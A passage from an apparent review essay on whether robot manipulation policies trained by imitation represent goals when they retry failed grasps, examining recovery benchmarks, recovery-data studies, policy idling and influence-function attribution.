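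Davies and colleagues report overall success rates for Tool Hang of 68% for the energy-based policy and 44% for the diffusion policy, the highest each reached in any evaluation of 50 test episodes. The difference of 24 percentage points does not measure retrying, because a policy that more often hangs the tool at the first attempt would also score higher. The diffusion policy may also have been a weak baseline. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated success rates are lower than those in the original diffusion policy paper, and suggest that different training settings are responsible. With 10 noise-removal steps, their diffusion policy failed every trial of even the easiest task, although Chi and colleagues controlled physical robots with 10 steps at run time. Davies and colleagues also describe one training curve inconsistently. According to the caption, the diffusion policy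 reaches 100% success after 90 passes through the data, but according to the main text it never exceeds 60%.

Davies and colleagues see the rise and fall in energy as a sign of physical reasoning, in which the policy tells failed contact from successful contact. But the energy measures how well an action sequence fits an observation, so it could rise in any unfamiliar scene, even one where nothing has gone wrong. A better test would compare the energy after a missed hook with the energy in equally unusual but harmless scenes. Their own hypothesis about the cause also suggests that the policy isn't relying on a represented goal. They think that moving down the energy slope brings unfamiliar cases closer to the training data, which would be state feedback with a wider basin of attraction than the diffusion policy has.

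They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had seen such retries in a plain cloned policy before, since earlier examples relied on planning, goal inputs or a hierarchy of policies. But Chi and colleagues' policy re-grasped mugs, which seems to be an earlier example. In both cases, the claim depends on the demonstrations containing no similar movements.

### A missed grasp when the data contain almost no recoveries

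The training data for the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for policies that do household tasks in simulation, came unusually close to containing no corrections to copy. Teams had 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks, averaging 6.6 minutes each. The simulated two-armed robot was hard to operate, so the data collectors divided every task into steps. When an operator failed a step, the collectors rolled the simulation back to the start of that step. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), which describes the winning entry, a modified version of π0.5, calls the recordings very idealised.

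With these data, one of the most common failures was that the gripper missed the object, closed on air and stayed closed, as expected from state feedback. The demonstrations almost never showed the robot reopening its gripper in that situation, so the arm got stuck. After small deviations, the policy often moved randomly or froze.

Larchenko and colleagues saw no recoveries in policies trained on a single task, but when they trained the same network on all 50 tasks, it picked up fallen objects and showed a range of other recoveries. In rare cases it also reopened an empty gripper, though this barely affected the overall success rate. This is perhaps the best evidence that a policy can retry without copying a demonstrated correction. Larchenko and colleagues suspect that the variety of tasks exposed the network to many more states and transitions. For example, a demonstration of clearing the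 floor would teach a policy to pick things up from the floor, even if they had fallen there during a different task. If so, the recovery in one task is an ordinary step copied from another and triggered by a similar scene.

Two features of the entry make the observation harder to interpret. The network started from the published weights of π0.5, whose training may have included recoveries. If the single-task versions started from the same weights, that training was not enough on its own to produce recoveries, but it may still have been necessary. The team also built a stage tracker that estimates how far the task has progressed and feeds the estimate back into the policy. When three estimates in a row point to the previous stage, the tracker goes back one stage so that the robot can attempt a subtask again. This hand-written voting rule may therefore have triggered some of the returns to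 an earlier step. Larchenko and colleagues emphasise that they built a competition entry with few controlled comparisons and cannot isolate what each component contributed.

To free the stuck gripper, they added another rule by hand. If the gripper is closed at a stage of a task where it was never closed in the training data, the program treats this as a failed grasp and opens the gripper fully. In selected tasks where failed grasps were common, this rule alone roughly doubled the success rate.

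The rule opens the gripper, but it contains no instruction to approach the object again, aim differently or check whether the object is in the gripper. The learned policy produces the rest of the retry. It seems that the policy could already grasp from an open-gripper scene and lacked only a way back to one. State feedback explains this well, because opening the gripper returns the policy to a familiar scene. This explanation does not rule out a goal representation, but the policy's ability to grasp again after the rule intervenes is no extra evidence for one.

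Engineers can also train the missing behaviour, as *FoRe* does with reinforcement learning. Its retry policy starts as a copy of the policy for approaching and grasping, and is rewarded only if a test lift succeeds. Its training therefore uses the outcome directly, which the BEHAVIOR entry's training does not.

Random variation also produced some apparent persistence. When a BEHAVIOR task required the robot to search for something, noise in its action generation kept it exploring. Larchenko and colleagues found that this worked surprisingly well, but the noise also led the robot to cover the same area repeatedly.

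### Counting recoveries on a physical robot

Episodes like these show that something can happen but not how often. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, counted recoveries on the SO-101, an inexpensive tabletop arm whose imprecise motors and loose joints cause many failures. They trained four policies on 100 human demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and inserting a pen into a holder. Three of the policies were VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and the small SmolVLA), and the fourth was ACT, the chunking policy of Zhao and colleagues, which has no pretraining on images and text. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

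The paper defines a recovery opportunity as a failure during a run, such as a dropped snack. The policy recovers if it restores a valid state and continues the task without human help. The recovery rate is the number of recoveries divided by the number of opportunities.

| Policy | Recoveries, all tasks | Recovery rate | Approximate 95% interval | Recoveries, packing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 17–50% | 6 of 12 |
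| Wall-X | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 11–36% | 5 of 17 |
| ACT | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 2–21% | 0 of 17 |
| SmolVLA | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 1–16% | 0 of 16 |

The counts are too small to justify the decimals in the rates. One more recovery would have doubled SmolVLA's rate. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. They assume that opportunities are independent, which is doubtful when several occur in the same run. The intervals overlap so much that the order of π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be due to chance, and so could the order of ACT and SmolVLA. The gap between the two stronger and the two weaker policies is more believable, particularly in packing, where the stronger two recovered in 11 of 29 opportunities and the weaker two in none of 33.

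The packing task contributed more than half of all recoveries, but it is also a task where state feedback can easily produce retries. Its demonstrations contain many images of an open gripper above a table with loose snacks. A snack that falls back onto the table looks like one not yet packed, so the policy can treat the retry as packing the next item. In colour sorting, the four policies together recovered once in 39 opportunities. They also rarely completed that task, so a lack of skill may explain the difference between the two tasks just as well.

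The denominators are uncertain too. Although the definition includes every failure event, Yu and Qiu list only 7 opportunities for ACT in colour sorting, where it failed all 20 trials. Someone evidently judged that many of those failures offered no chance to recover, and a stricter or more generous judge would get different rates.

Repeated attempts were much more common than recoveries. Yu and Qiu use the term "repetition loop" for repeated, oscillating or redundant actions that make no meaningful progress. They found such loops in 91% to 100% of failed trials, depending on the policy. They write that each failed trial received one main failure label, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so the labels must overlap.

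A retry and a repetition loop may begin identically. An observer records a recovery if the third grasp holds, or a loop if the tenth fails like the first nine. Friction, the object's position and random variation in the movement can determine which happens. A policy can therefore retry often and still have a low recovery rate, and a high rate doesn't show that the policy detected its failures.

In state mismatch, another of their categories, a policy continues to later steps after an earlier one has failed, for instance by performing the transport step without having picked up the object. This occurred in 98% of ACT's failed trials and 46% of π0.5's. A policy that depended on a correct representation of "object in gripper" should not move an empty gripper to the box, though the error may lie in perception. The lower figure for π0.5 could reflect better perception, more varied training data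 or a goal representation, and the benchmark does not distinguish among these explanations. Pretraining alone did not guarantee recovery, since SmolVLA was also pretrained.

### Whether ordinary success predicts recovery

On the SO-101, the policies rank in the same order by overall success as by recovery. Their average success rates are 56.25% for π0.5, 51.25% for Wall-X, 33.75% for ACT and 32.5% for SmolVLA. The two measures are not independent, though, because a run that includes a recovery can end as a success. Policies that fail in different places also have different problems to recover from, so their recovery rates are not strictly comparable.

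Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, designed a simulated benchmark that starts every policy from the same off-course situations. They collected runs in which a robot had gone off course. Most came from policies acting on their own or with artificially disturbed commands, and human operators created some. Three annotators independently marked the point at which each deviation had become stable, and the benchmark stores all the actions up to that point. To test a policy, the simulator resets the task, replays the stored actions and then gives the policy control, along with the original instruction, a fresh observation history and the full time limit.

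A scene entered the benchmark only if four reference policies, given five attempts each, succeeded in 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts. This removed scenes that were nearly trivial or nearly impossible. Li and colleagues also checked that the replay placed the robot's hand and the objects within two millimetres of their original positions. The benchmark contains 2,000 scenes from two simulation suites, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and 400 of them are test scenes.

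Among policies that were already good at a task, a small advantage in success rate from the normal starting position was a poor guide to recovery. On LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM completed 98.83% of tasks from the normal start but only 48.00% from the off-course scenes. π0.5 completed fewer tasks from the normal start, 94.17%, but recovered in more scenes, 64.40%. Fast-WAM scored 96.83% and 54.00%. The comparison covers only six policies, all with success rates above 85% from the normal start, so success might predict recovery better across a wider range of ability.

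UnifoLM's result also limits what a near-perfect success rate can show about goals. A policy could reach almost 99% by responding correctly to the scenes that normally occur in a successful run. If it had learned to bring about the outcome by any available means, its success rate would probably drop less when the scene changes but the desired outcome stays the same. A lack of skill in unusual positions could also explain the drop, but another policy with a similar robot and the same instruction could recover in many of these scenes.

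On RoboTwin, Li and colleagues compared how often policies recovered from their own mistakes and from those of other policies. Policies recovered from their own mistakes in 15% to 20% of attempts, depending on the policy, while the best alternative policy for the same groups of scenes recovered in 58% to 70%. The benchmark exaggerates this contrast because annotators discarded any deviation that the source policy later corrected in the original run, leaving only mistakes from which it had failed to recover. For the same reason, the benchmark's rates do not show how often policies recover in everyday operation.

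The source policies still succeeded in 15% to 20% of new attempts from nearly the same positions where they had already failed. The test had cleared their history, so random sampling, small replay differences and the renewed time allowance are more likely explanations than learning from the mistake.

Recovery also depended on the stage of the task. The policy LingBot-VA recovered in 86.36% of RoboTwin attempts when the arm was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 21.74% when it was badly positioned while placing one. State feedback would often produce this pattern, since the demonstrations include approaches from many positions but fewer cases of an object held at an odd angle over its destination. The pattern isn't general, since Fast-WAM recovered in 65.22% of the same placing scenes, and there were only 23 of them.

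Li and colleagues then moved the starting point of π0.5 on LIBERO back by 30 steps, to a moment when less had gone wrong. Its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0% with the policy unchanged. When a separate vision-language model, trained to spot the point of deviation, triggered the same 30-step rewind during a run, the rate rose to 77.0%. As with the reopened gripper in the BEHAVIOR entry, an outside mechanism restored a more ordinary scene, and the policy then did better. Rewinding is possible only in a simulator, and an earlier scene may be easier even for a policy that represents its goal.

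### Policies that stop instead of retrying

A failed policy may also stop moving. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) call this policy idling. The robot stays within a small region of positions, often just before a difficult step such as grasping a glass or inserting a connector. They detect idling by checking whether the robot's joint positions or predicted actions have changed by less than a set amount for a certain time. They observed it across different tasks, network designs and training methods.

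Chen and colleagues trace much of the stalling to the demonstrations. People slow down or pause before a delicate movement, and the policy learns to do the same. A person resumes once the fingers are lined up, but a policy without memory can stay stuck, because an image that leads to almost no movement is followed by an almost identical one. The same copying and state feedback that can produce a retry can therefore also hold a robot in place. Too little data, or several equally good actions in the same situation, may also cause or worsen the problem.

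Developers can remove pauses from the training data or let the robot execute longer chunks before it takes in a new image. Chen and colleagues found that such measures need careful tuning and can make the policy less reactive or less precise. Their own method leaves the trained policy alone and disturbs the robot when it idles. In simulation, the program replaces the predicted action with a position slightly closer to the one in which the arms started:

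$$a_\delta = \sigma s_t + (1-\sigma)s_0$$

Here $s_t$ is the current joint positions, $s_0$ is the starting joint positions, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the nudge. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the new command lies 40% of the way back to the starting position. Across nine simulated two-armed tasks, each tested 1,000 times, the nudges raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points. On a physical robot hand that had to insert a connector, the program lifted the arm by five centimetres after a pause and then let the policy resume. This raised success by 15 to 35 points, but with only 20 trials, each additional success adds 5 points.

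The program withdraws the hand when its movement falls below a threshold, whether or not the connector is in the socket. An onlooker who did not know this might well credit the robot with determination on seeing the hand stop, withdraw and try again. Because the program starts the retry, the retry cannot be evidence that the policy detected its failure. Idling does not prove that the policy does not represent the goal, since it may only lack the skill for the final centimetre.

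## Whether the demonstrations already contained the corrections

The re-grasped mugs, the second attempt with the hook and the rare reopened gripper in the BEHAVIOR entry are striking mainly because they seem untaught, which is hard to establish. A person steering a robot arm often closes the gripper beside an object, opens it, shifts it by a centimetre and closes it again. The episode is then recorded in the dataset as a success, because the label is based on the final scene, and usually nobody notes how many attempts it took.

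### Repairs inside successful recordings

Zhao, Tompson and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHA Unleashed*, collected over 26,000 demonstrations of five two-armed tasks, including hanging a shirt, tying a shoelace and inserting gears. Thirty-five operators used ten robots in two buildings over eight months. They worked from written instructions without a researcher supervising them, and their methods varied widely. The team trained a separate diffusion policy for each task and gave the policies no instruction or goal image as input.

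The policies retried in every task. When a shirt slid off the hanger, the policy put it back on, and after a failed insertion it reoriented the part and tried again. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the policies or the operators retried. They noticed that shorter recordings tended to contain fewer mistakes, so they took a random quarter of the shirt data and used length as a rough filter.

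| Recordings kept | Number | Success on the easier shirt task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,164 | 30% |
| Shortest 75% (under 43 seconds) | 1,623 | 30% |
| Shortest 50% (under 29 seconds) | 1,082 | 55% |
| Shortest 25% (under 20 seconds) | 541 | 40% |

The shortest quarter of the demonstrations was mostly free of mistakes. Zhao and colleagues speculate that some flawed data may be necessary because it contains recoveries and retries. That would explain the drop from 55% to 40%, but so would the smaller number of demonstrations. If each figure rests on 20 trials, as in their main experiments, the drop is three trials. The comparison also omits how often each policy retried, which is the most relevant number.

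Failures on cases missing from the data are more informative. The policy could flatten and centre a shirt that lay up to 60 degrees askew, but it usually failed when the shirt lay face-down or turned by 180 degrees, cases absent from the training set. The shoelace policy likewise failed when the shoe tipped over or the laces tangled. Recovery was roughly limited to the kinds of situations in the recordings, although lack of skill could explain these failures even in a policy with a goal.

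Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, to gauge how common such repairs are. They distinguish two kinds of repair by where the robot ends up after going off course at time $t$. A recovery segment, in their narrow sense, brings it back to a state like those that demonstrators passed through before $t$. A correction segment takes it forward to a state that normally comes after $t$. If the robot has gripped a cup badly, letting go and rising above it would be a recovery, while working the cup into a firm grip would be a correction.

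At least one return occurred in 3.68% of the episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%, or about 370 and 1,660 of every 10,000 episodes. Hu and colleagues consider this too little data for learning a reliable skill, and they may be right. But with this many examples, we can't assume that a policy trained on such data has never seen a retry.

### Adding returns and corrections on purpose

Hu and colleagues then deliberately collected the missing material. They trained a policy on complete demonstrations and let it run. When it was about to fail, an operator took over with a virtual-reality controller, moved the robot back to a familiar state, completed the current step and ended the episode. To show the operator which positions were familiar, an overlay on the camera image marked where the grippers had spent their time in the original demonstrations. Over several rounds, the team added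 these recordings to the data and retrained the policy with the same imitation objective.

Returning helps because it allows another attempt. If a step succeeds with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.5$, five attempts all fail only about 3% of the time. The return is also easier to learn than the step, since the robot can return to any one of many familiar states but must hit a narrow target to finish. In this explanation, retrying combines a copied correction with state feedback. The policy copies how the operator moved back, then makes its ordinary attempt because the scene is familiar again.

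With five hours of mixed data, the policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with the 75% that the *ALOHA Unleashed* policy reached on its easier shirt task, for which they estimate about 89 hours of demonstrations. That estimate covers only the 5,345 demonstrations of the easier task, although the policy that scored 75% trained on 8,658 demonstrations, including some of the harder version. The comparison suggests that the kind of data matters, but it can't isolate the effect of returns because the robots, networks and test conditions also differed.

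The comparisons within their own laboratory are better controlled. On shirt hanging, the mixed data was at least twice as efficient as complete demonstrations alone. It also beat an established method in which operators intervene without having to go back first. In simulation, operators using that method recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of return, compared with one to two under the new rules.

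Hu and colleagues also counted the returns in successful runs. Policies from later rounds made more returns on average, and their success rate rose roughly in line with that number. Later rounds also had more data of every kind, so this does not establish that a given policy would do better by returning more often. It does support the claim that a policy can acquire the habit of returning by training on recordings of people returning. By contrast, a policy trained only on complete demonstrations succeeded in one unusually long simulated run without ever returning, because it kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in.

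*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of recovery data more systematically. It fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 expert demonstrations per task, along with 50, 100 or 200 recovery episodes (the 1x, 2x and 4x conditions). At a preset stage of each disturbed trial, a person moved the object, interfered with the arms or forced a slip. The figures below are averages over water pouring and towel folding, with ten trials of each.

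| Recovery data | Undisturbed | Disturbed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain π0.5) | 35% | 20% |
| 1x | 40% | 30% |
| 2x | 70% | 65% |
| 4x | 80% | 75% |

Success under disturbance rose from 4 of 20 trials to 15 of 20, a large change even for so small a sample. But undisturbed success rose by 45 percentage points, nearly as much as the 55-point rise under disturbance, so the added recordings seem to have improved the policy's general skill as well.

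Labelling mattered as well as the amount of data. Liufu and colleagues give every training frame a value between 0 and 1. Successful and corrective movements get 1, the mistakes that precede a correction get 0, and failed runs get a score that falls towards the end. The policy receives this value as an extra input, and at run time the program always sets it to 1. In towel folding, a policy trained on the same 4x data succeeded in 70% of disturbed trials with the values, but only 20% without them. The policy without the values also succeeded in only 20% of undisturbed trials, half the rate of a policy trained only on successes, presumably because it copied the mistakes along with the corrections. So corrections in the training data do not guarantee recovery, and finding some there does not prove that a particular retry came from them.

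In simulation, the same researchers removed all failed, clumsy and recovery episodes from the training data for their baseline policies. During testing, they held the gripper open for about a second as it began to grasp. Plain π0.5 completed 15.0% of runs in standard scenes and 15.4% in randomised ones, but most of these successes came from two of the ten tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler. Averaged over both kinds of scene, π0.5 succeeded about as often in these two tasks with the disturbance as without it, probably because they require little gripping. It averaged about 4% on the other eight tasks, so the overall rates probably overstate its ability to recover without demonstrated corrections.

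Even so, π0.5 still recovered a little, succeeding in about a fifth of the disturbed runs on a task of arranging coloured blocks. State feedback could account for this, since a block still looks like one to pick up after the gripper fails to grasp it. π0.5 had also been trained earlier on other robot data, which the researchers did not filter.

### New failures of familiar kinds

A policy might reproduce individual corrections or learn to correct a whole range of errors. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FSR-Bench, a benchmark whose training and test failures come from different distributions. It covers 36 failure scenarios in five simulated two-armed tasks. Some scenarios need only one corrective operation, such as re-grasping after a miss, while others, such as a tipped object or an occupied target, need several operations or both arms.

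For training, the team picked the size of each displacement uniformly from a fixed range and recorded 50 corrections for each type of recovery. For testing, they ran policies without recovery training and measured how far off the policies were when they failed. They then fitted a distribution to these measurements and drew new displacements from it. The simulator let the objects move and settle before the policy took over. The tests therefore use newly generated scenes with errors that resemble those policies really make.

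The VLA π0 recovered in 38.8% of the easier cases and 15.8% of the harder ones. For RDT-1B, another large policy, the figures were 21.8% and 2.6%. An action-for-action replay would rarely work in these new scenes, so the policies must have generalised to some extent. They may not have generalised far, because the kinds of failure were the same in training and testing. A policy that has seen corrections for errors of one and three centimetres may only need to interpolate for an error of two. A stricter version of the benchmark would train on some kinds of failure, such as missed grasps, and test on others, such as tipped pots. The benchmark also has no condition without corrective data, so it doesn't measure how much the policies would have recovered anyway.

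In a separate experiment on ordinary tasks, Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the training errors, using the same number of corrective recordings for each. Their π0 system's average success rate was 44.4% when they sampled errors uniformly from a range, and 56.6% when they sampled from the same range according to the distribution of observed failures. Corrections evidently helped more when they were close to the errors that the policy was likely to make. This fits generalisation over short distances better than a general drive towards the outcome.

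The policies had also learned corrections that they did not reliably start by themselves. When Xiao and colleagues added an external monitor, which checks the positions of the gripper, object and target and issues instructions such as re-grasping, π0's score on the easier failures rose to 57.2% with the same training data. Similarly, in *FoRe*, the ordinary approach-and-grasp policy carried out the retries without any special retry training after a force signal had indicated a failed grasp, and overall success rose from 76.2% to 82.4%. As with the reopened gripper in the BEHAVIOR entry, the policy could grasp again once something else had started the retry.

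### Tracing a retry to its source

To find out which recordings produced a particular retry, one could delete each recording in turn, retrain the policy and see whether the retry still happens. With thousands of recordings, this would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) adapted them to behaviour cloning in *CUPID*.

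Let $(s,a)$ be a state and action from a demonstration and $(s',a')$ a state and action from a run of the trained policy. The influence of the demonstrated step on the policy's action is

$$\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss on the demonstrated step, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Multiplying $-H^{-1}$ by the gradient of $\ell$ estimates how the parameters would shift if training gave the demonstrated step slightly more weight. Multiplying the result by the remaining gradient estimates how that shift would change the log-probability of $a'$. A positive value means more weight on the demonstrated step would make the policy's action more likely.

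Agia and colleagues mainly ask which demonstrations help a robot succeed. They add up the influences over each demonstration, counting successful runs positively and failed runs negatively, and use the totals to choose training data. On a simulated benchmark, they report training state-of-the-art diffusion policies on less than 33% of the data.

For a retry, a demonstration's influence on individual actions is more useful than its total effect on success. An investigator could rank every demonstrated step by its influence on the robot's action of reopening the gripper over the dropped cup. If the top-ranked steps were operators reopening an empty gripper, the robot likely copied the correction. If they were ordinary first approaches, state feedback would be a more plausible explanation. Neither result would rule out a goal representation, since the network may have formed one from those same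 demonstrations.

The ranking would also need checking, because the formula is a first-order approximation that assumes training has reached a minimum, and $H$ takes too much computation to calculate exactly in large networks. If 200 recordings contain nearly the same re-grasp, deleting any one of them changes little, so an investigator would have to add up the scores of the whole group. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a behaviour in a language model during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution methods could locate its source. The results for individual training samples flipped between random seeds. Imitation learning is a different setting, but a ranking that put a set of re-grasps at the top would be more convincing if the retries disappeared after retraining without them.

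### Removing every correction

Such a retraining experiment begins with finding the corrections. Engineers already label retries to help weight recordings for behaviour cloning. Annotators mark a small number of moments at which an operator tries again, and a value model, which estimates how well the task is going, learns from these marks that the situation got worse around the mistake and better with the repair. A model that assumes steady progress can miss this dip. Stretches of a recording are then weighted by these estimates, so that harmful errors count for less and useful repairs remain. A few marks are enough for this weighting, but to remove every correction, annotators would have to search every episode, including for small realignments, because He and colleagues found that a policy can copy from very little data.

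The next step is to remove the corrections from the demonstrations and train a new policy. A control policy should be trained with an equal amount of ordinary recording removed instead, so that dataset size can't explain a difference between the two. Matching the scenes is harder. The corrections also include scenes with cups tipped over or in odd places, and the policy may depend more on training with those scenes than on training with the repairs. To keep such scenes in the data, operators could replace the corrections with new first attempts that begin with the cup already tipped or displaced.

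This treatment does not work for one scene, in which the gripper has closed on nothing beside a cup. That normally happens only after a miss, and any recording in which the gripper then reopens is itself a correction. The scene has to stay out of the retained data, and a retry there would be the best evidence of a goal.

The researchers would then train each version with several random seeds, starting from weights pretrained on data without robot corrections. They would place all the policies in the same failed scenes and count retries as well as successes, because a policy that reopens its gripper and misses again has still retried.

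Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a cloned robot policy, and the closest comparisons each leave some difference uncontrolled. *SimRetract* (2026), on a robot that takes over a retractor during surgery, compares π0 trained on 500 expert episodes and 1,000 recovery episodes with a version trained on the 500 expert episodes alone. Both versions get 15,000 updates and the same number of training draws, but the expert-only version sees far fewer distinct episodes. Xiao and colleagues, without using the monitor, kept the amount of data equal by replacing 50 ordinary recordings per type of error with 50 corrective ones. π0's average success on five tasks rose from 31.6% to 40.8%. But the corrective recordings also introduced new scenes, and success rates do not show how often the policy retried.

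*ICPRL* (2026) comes closer to measuring persistence, although it concerns models that solve physics puzzles rather than robots. It compared two versions trained on the same number of samples. One learned from solutions that often included five to ten attempts, and the other learned only from solutions that worked the first time. The version trained without failures did well on its first attempt but often stopped improving on later ones. This suggests that a model needs examples of failure to learn how to use its own failures. But one set of solutions came from expert models and the other from a systematic search, so the missing failures may not be the whole explanation.

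The result is harder to predict for large VLAs. Hu and colleagues note that some of these models have shown recoveries, but that it is unclear whether they develop them systematically. The BEHAVIOR entry, whose fine-tuning data contained almost no corrections, suggests that reopening an empty gripper would become rare but not disappear.

### A copied skill can still serve a goal

If someone ran the experiment and the retries vanished, a defender of the goal-representation account could reply that the result shows where the policy got the skill but is only weak evidence about what controls it now. A child who learns from a parent how to retie a shoelace may still want the shoe to stay on. The rats that Adams and Dickinson studied also had to learn to press a lever, yet they pressed it less once they disliked the food it had brought.

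The defender can also argue that corrections may be what makes it useful for a network to represent whether a grasp succeeded. In flawless recordings, a closed gripper near the table is always followed by a lift, so a policy can fit the data without representing whether the gripper holds a cup. Once the recordings include empty grippers that reopen, the same arm posture requires lifting after a successful grasp and reopening after a failed one. The network can then reduce its loss by encoding whether the grasp succeeded. Removing the corrections from the training data might therefore remove both the retries and the representation behind them.

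This reply is sound, but it does not show that the robot represents a goal either. Registering that the gripper is empty only requires perceiving the present scene, whereas a goal representation must also specify which state the robot is to bring about. A network that links "empty gripper" to "open and go back" would fit the same recordings. The value input of Liufu and colleagues does not specify such a state either. In towel folding, setting it to 1 instead of 0 raised success from 14 to 22 of 30 runs, so the policy's actions clearly depend on it. But the input distinguishes better from worse ways of folding the towel and does not specify any other outcome.

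Removing the corrections from the training data would be more informative if the retries continued than if they stopped. If they stopped, the policy might have been copying a reflex, or it might have needed the corrections to learn a goal. If the policy still reopened an empty gripper after every such example had been removed, including from its pretraining data, copying would no longer be a plausible explanation. State feedback would then have to explain why an image that should lead to a lift led to a second grasp.

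## How a policy can recover without representing an outcome

A case small enough to calculate by hand is the easiest place to start judging whether state feedback can explain a second grasp in a scene where the recordings contain only lifts.

### A clone that always returns to 10

Suppose a robot hand moves along a track marked in centimetres, and the target is at 10 in every demonstration. From position $x$, the expert moves by $0.5(10-x)$, half the remaining distance. A clone that receives only $x$ can match this perfectly with the rule $5-0.5x$. If someone pushes the hand to 4, the clone moves it to 7, then to 8.5 and 9.25. Each step halves the distance to 10, wherever on the track the hand starts. Under Flint's definition, the hand belongs to a very robust optimizing system.

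If the target moves to 14, the hand still settles at 10, because the clone receives no information about the target. An observer who had only pushed the hand would have concluded that it was seeking the target. The hand settles at 10 because 5 and $0.5x$ cancel out there, not because the clone contains that number.

Giving the clone the target's position $o$ as a second input may not help. Its rule then has the form $a+b\,o-0.5x$, and because $o$ was 10 in every demonstration, any $a$ and $b$ with $a+10b=5$ fit the data with zero loss. With the target at 14, the hand settles at $10+8b$. If $b=0$, the clone ignores the target and the hand stops at 10. If $b=0.25$, the hand stops at 12, and if $b=0.5$, it reaches the target at 14.

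The details of training then determine which rule the clone learns. Gradient descent on a linear rule, starting from zero weights, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the target's position is given in centimetres, $b$ is about 0.495 and the hand settles at 13.96, but if the same position is given in metres, the hand settles at 10.04. Changing the units turns a clone that follows the target into one that ignores it, without affecting the loss on the demonstrations. This may partly explain why Park and Levine's success rates varied so much when they rescaled the inputs.

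Varying the target in the demonstrations removes the ambiguity. If they include targets at 6, 10 and 14, only $0.5(o-x)$ fits them all. When the target moves from 10 to 14, a clone trained on these demonstrations moves the hand to 12, 13 and 13.5. It tracks its target, so it would pass the moved-target test that the first clone failed.

The policy still doesn't need a separate representation of the outcome. A wrist camera might supply only the offset $d=o-x$, and the rule $0.5d$ would produce the same movements. Nothing in this policy represents "hand at 14" or any other final position. The hand stops when the offset is zero because the rule then outputs zero. The rule has no variable that one could set to make the hand stop beside the target instead, even if one argues, as Rosenblueth and colleagues would, that zero offset is the goal. Adding 2 to the offset would shift the stopping point,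 but only by giving the policy a false reading of where the target is, like tampering with a thermostat's thermometer.

### Recovery from a table of stored movements

The clone could recover without learning a formula. For example, a program could store a single demonstration starting at 0, in which the expert moved by 5, then by 2.5 from position 5, then by 1.25 from position 7.5, and so on. At each step, the program finds the stored position closest to the hand and repeats the expert's movement from there. If someone pushes the hand to 4, it goes to 6.5, 7.75, 9 and 9.625. But if someone pushes it to 12, the closest stored position is the last one, where the expert was barely moving, so the hand stays near 12.

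He and colleagues propose that a diffusion policy trained on little data does something similar, with images in place of positions. They call this an action lookup table. In the cup-grasping experiment described earlier, the 30 training positions left an empty square in the middle of the workspace. With a single demonstration per position, the policy never had to choose between several demonstrated movements for the same scene. It received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist. The similarity score for an output sequence $\tau^{(r)}$ is

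$$\mathcal{S} = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}$$

Here $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points of two sequences. The score depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. If the two nearest sequences are 10 centimetres apart, an output that deviates from the nearest by 1 centimetre scores 0.9. The score also doesn't measure whether the movement was useful.

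He and colleagues placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and took it out of the fixed camera's view. They expected a policy that could generalise to blend neighbouring movements in the first test and get gradually worse in the other two. Instead, the tested policy's output stayed close to a training sequence throughout. When the cup stood between four training positions, the policy chose one of the four corresponding sequences.

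The pictures of a cat and a dog replaced only the fixed camera's image. The cup remained at a training position, and the policy still had the wrist camera. This may explain why the policy chose the right sequence for the cup's position in five of seven scenes with altered lighting, extra objects or irrelevant pictures. It chose a wrong one in the other two. Unfamiliar images tended to produce the same one or two sequences, which He and colleagues call a default behaviour.

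They then built the table explicitly. An image network converts each recorded moment into a short list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for two altered copies of the same moment and dissimilar lists for different moments. When the robot runs, the program finds the recorded moment whose list is most similar to the current moment's list and replays the movement that followed it. If even the best match is poor, the program flags the scene as unfamiliar.

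On the physical robot, this table and the diffusion policy both grasped the cup in 100% of runs from the training positions. A lookup took about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and the table's model needed 45.5 megabytes, compared with 5.3 gigabytes. But we can't tell from these runs which one grasps more reliably, because both scored perfectly, and a table should do best when every cup position is already in it. A cruder table, which compared raw pixels, also identified the right recording every time but completed only 63.3% of the runs, so choosing the right recording is evidently not enough to finish the task.

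Two smaller experiments help explain the copying. In the first, He and colleagues trained a diffusion network of about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 training points, its outputs landed on those points, and with 100,000 it reproduced the whole outline. On other shapes, the network filled short gaps between neighbouring points even when data were scarce, so they write that memorisation is "not absolute". In the second, they held back a third of the cup data and stopped training when the loss on that third was lowest. The resulting policy could not yet reproduce the movements it had trained on, which suggests that overfitting was needed for accurate grasps.

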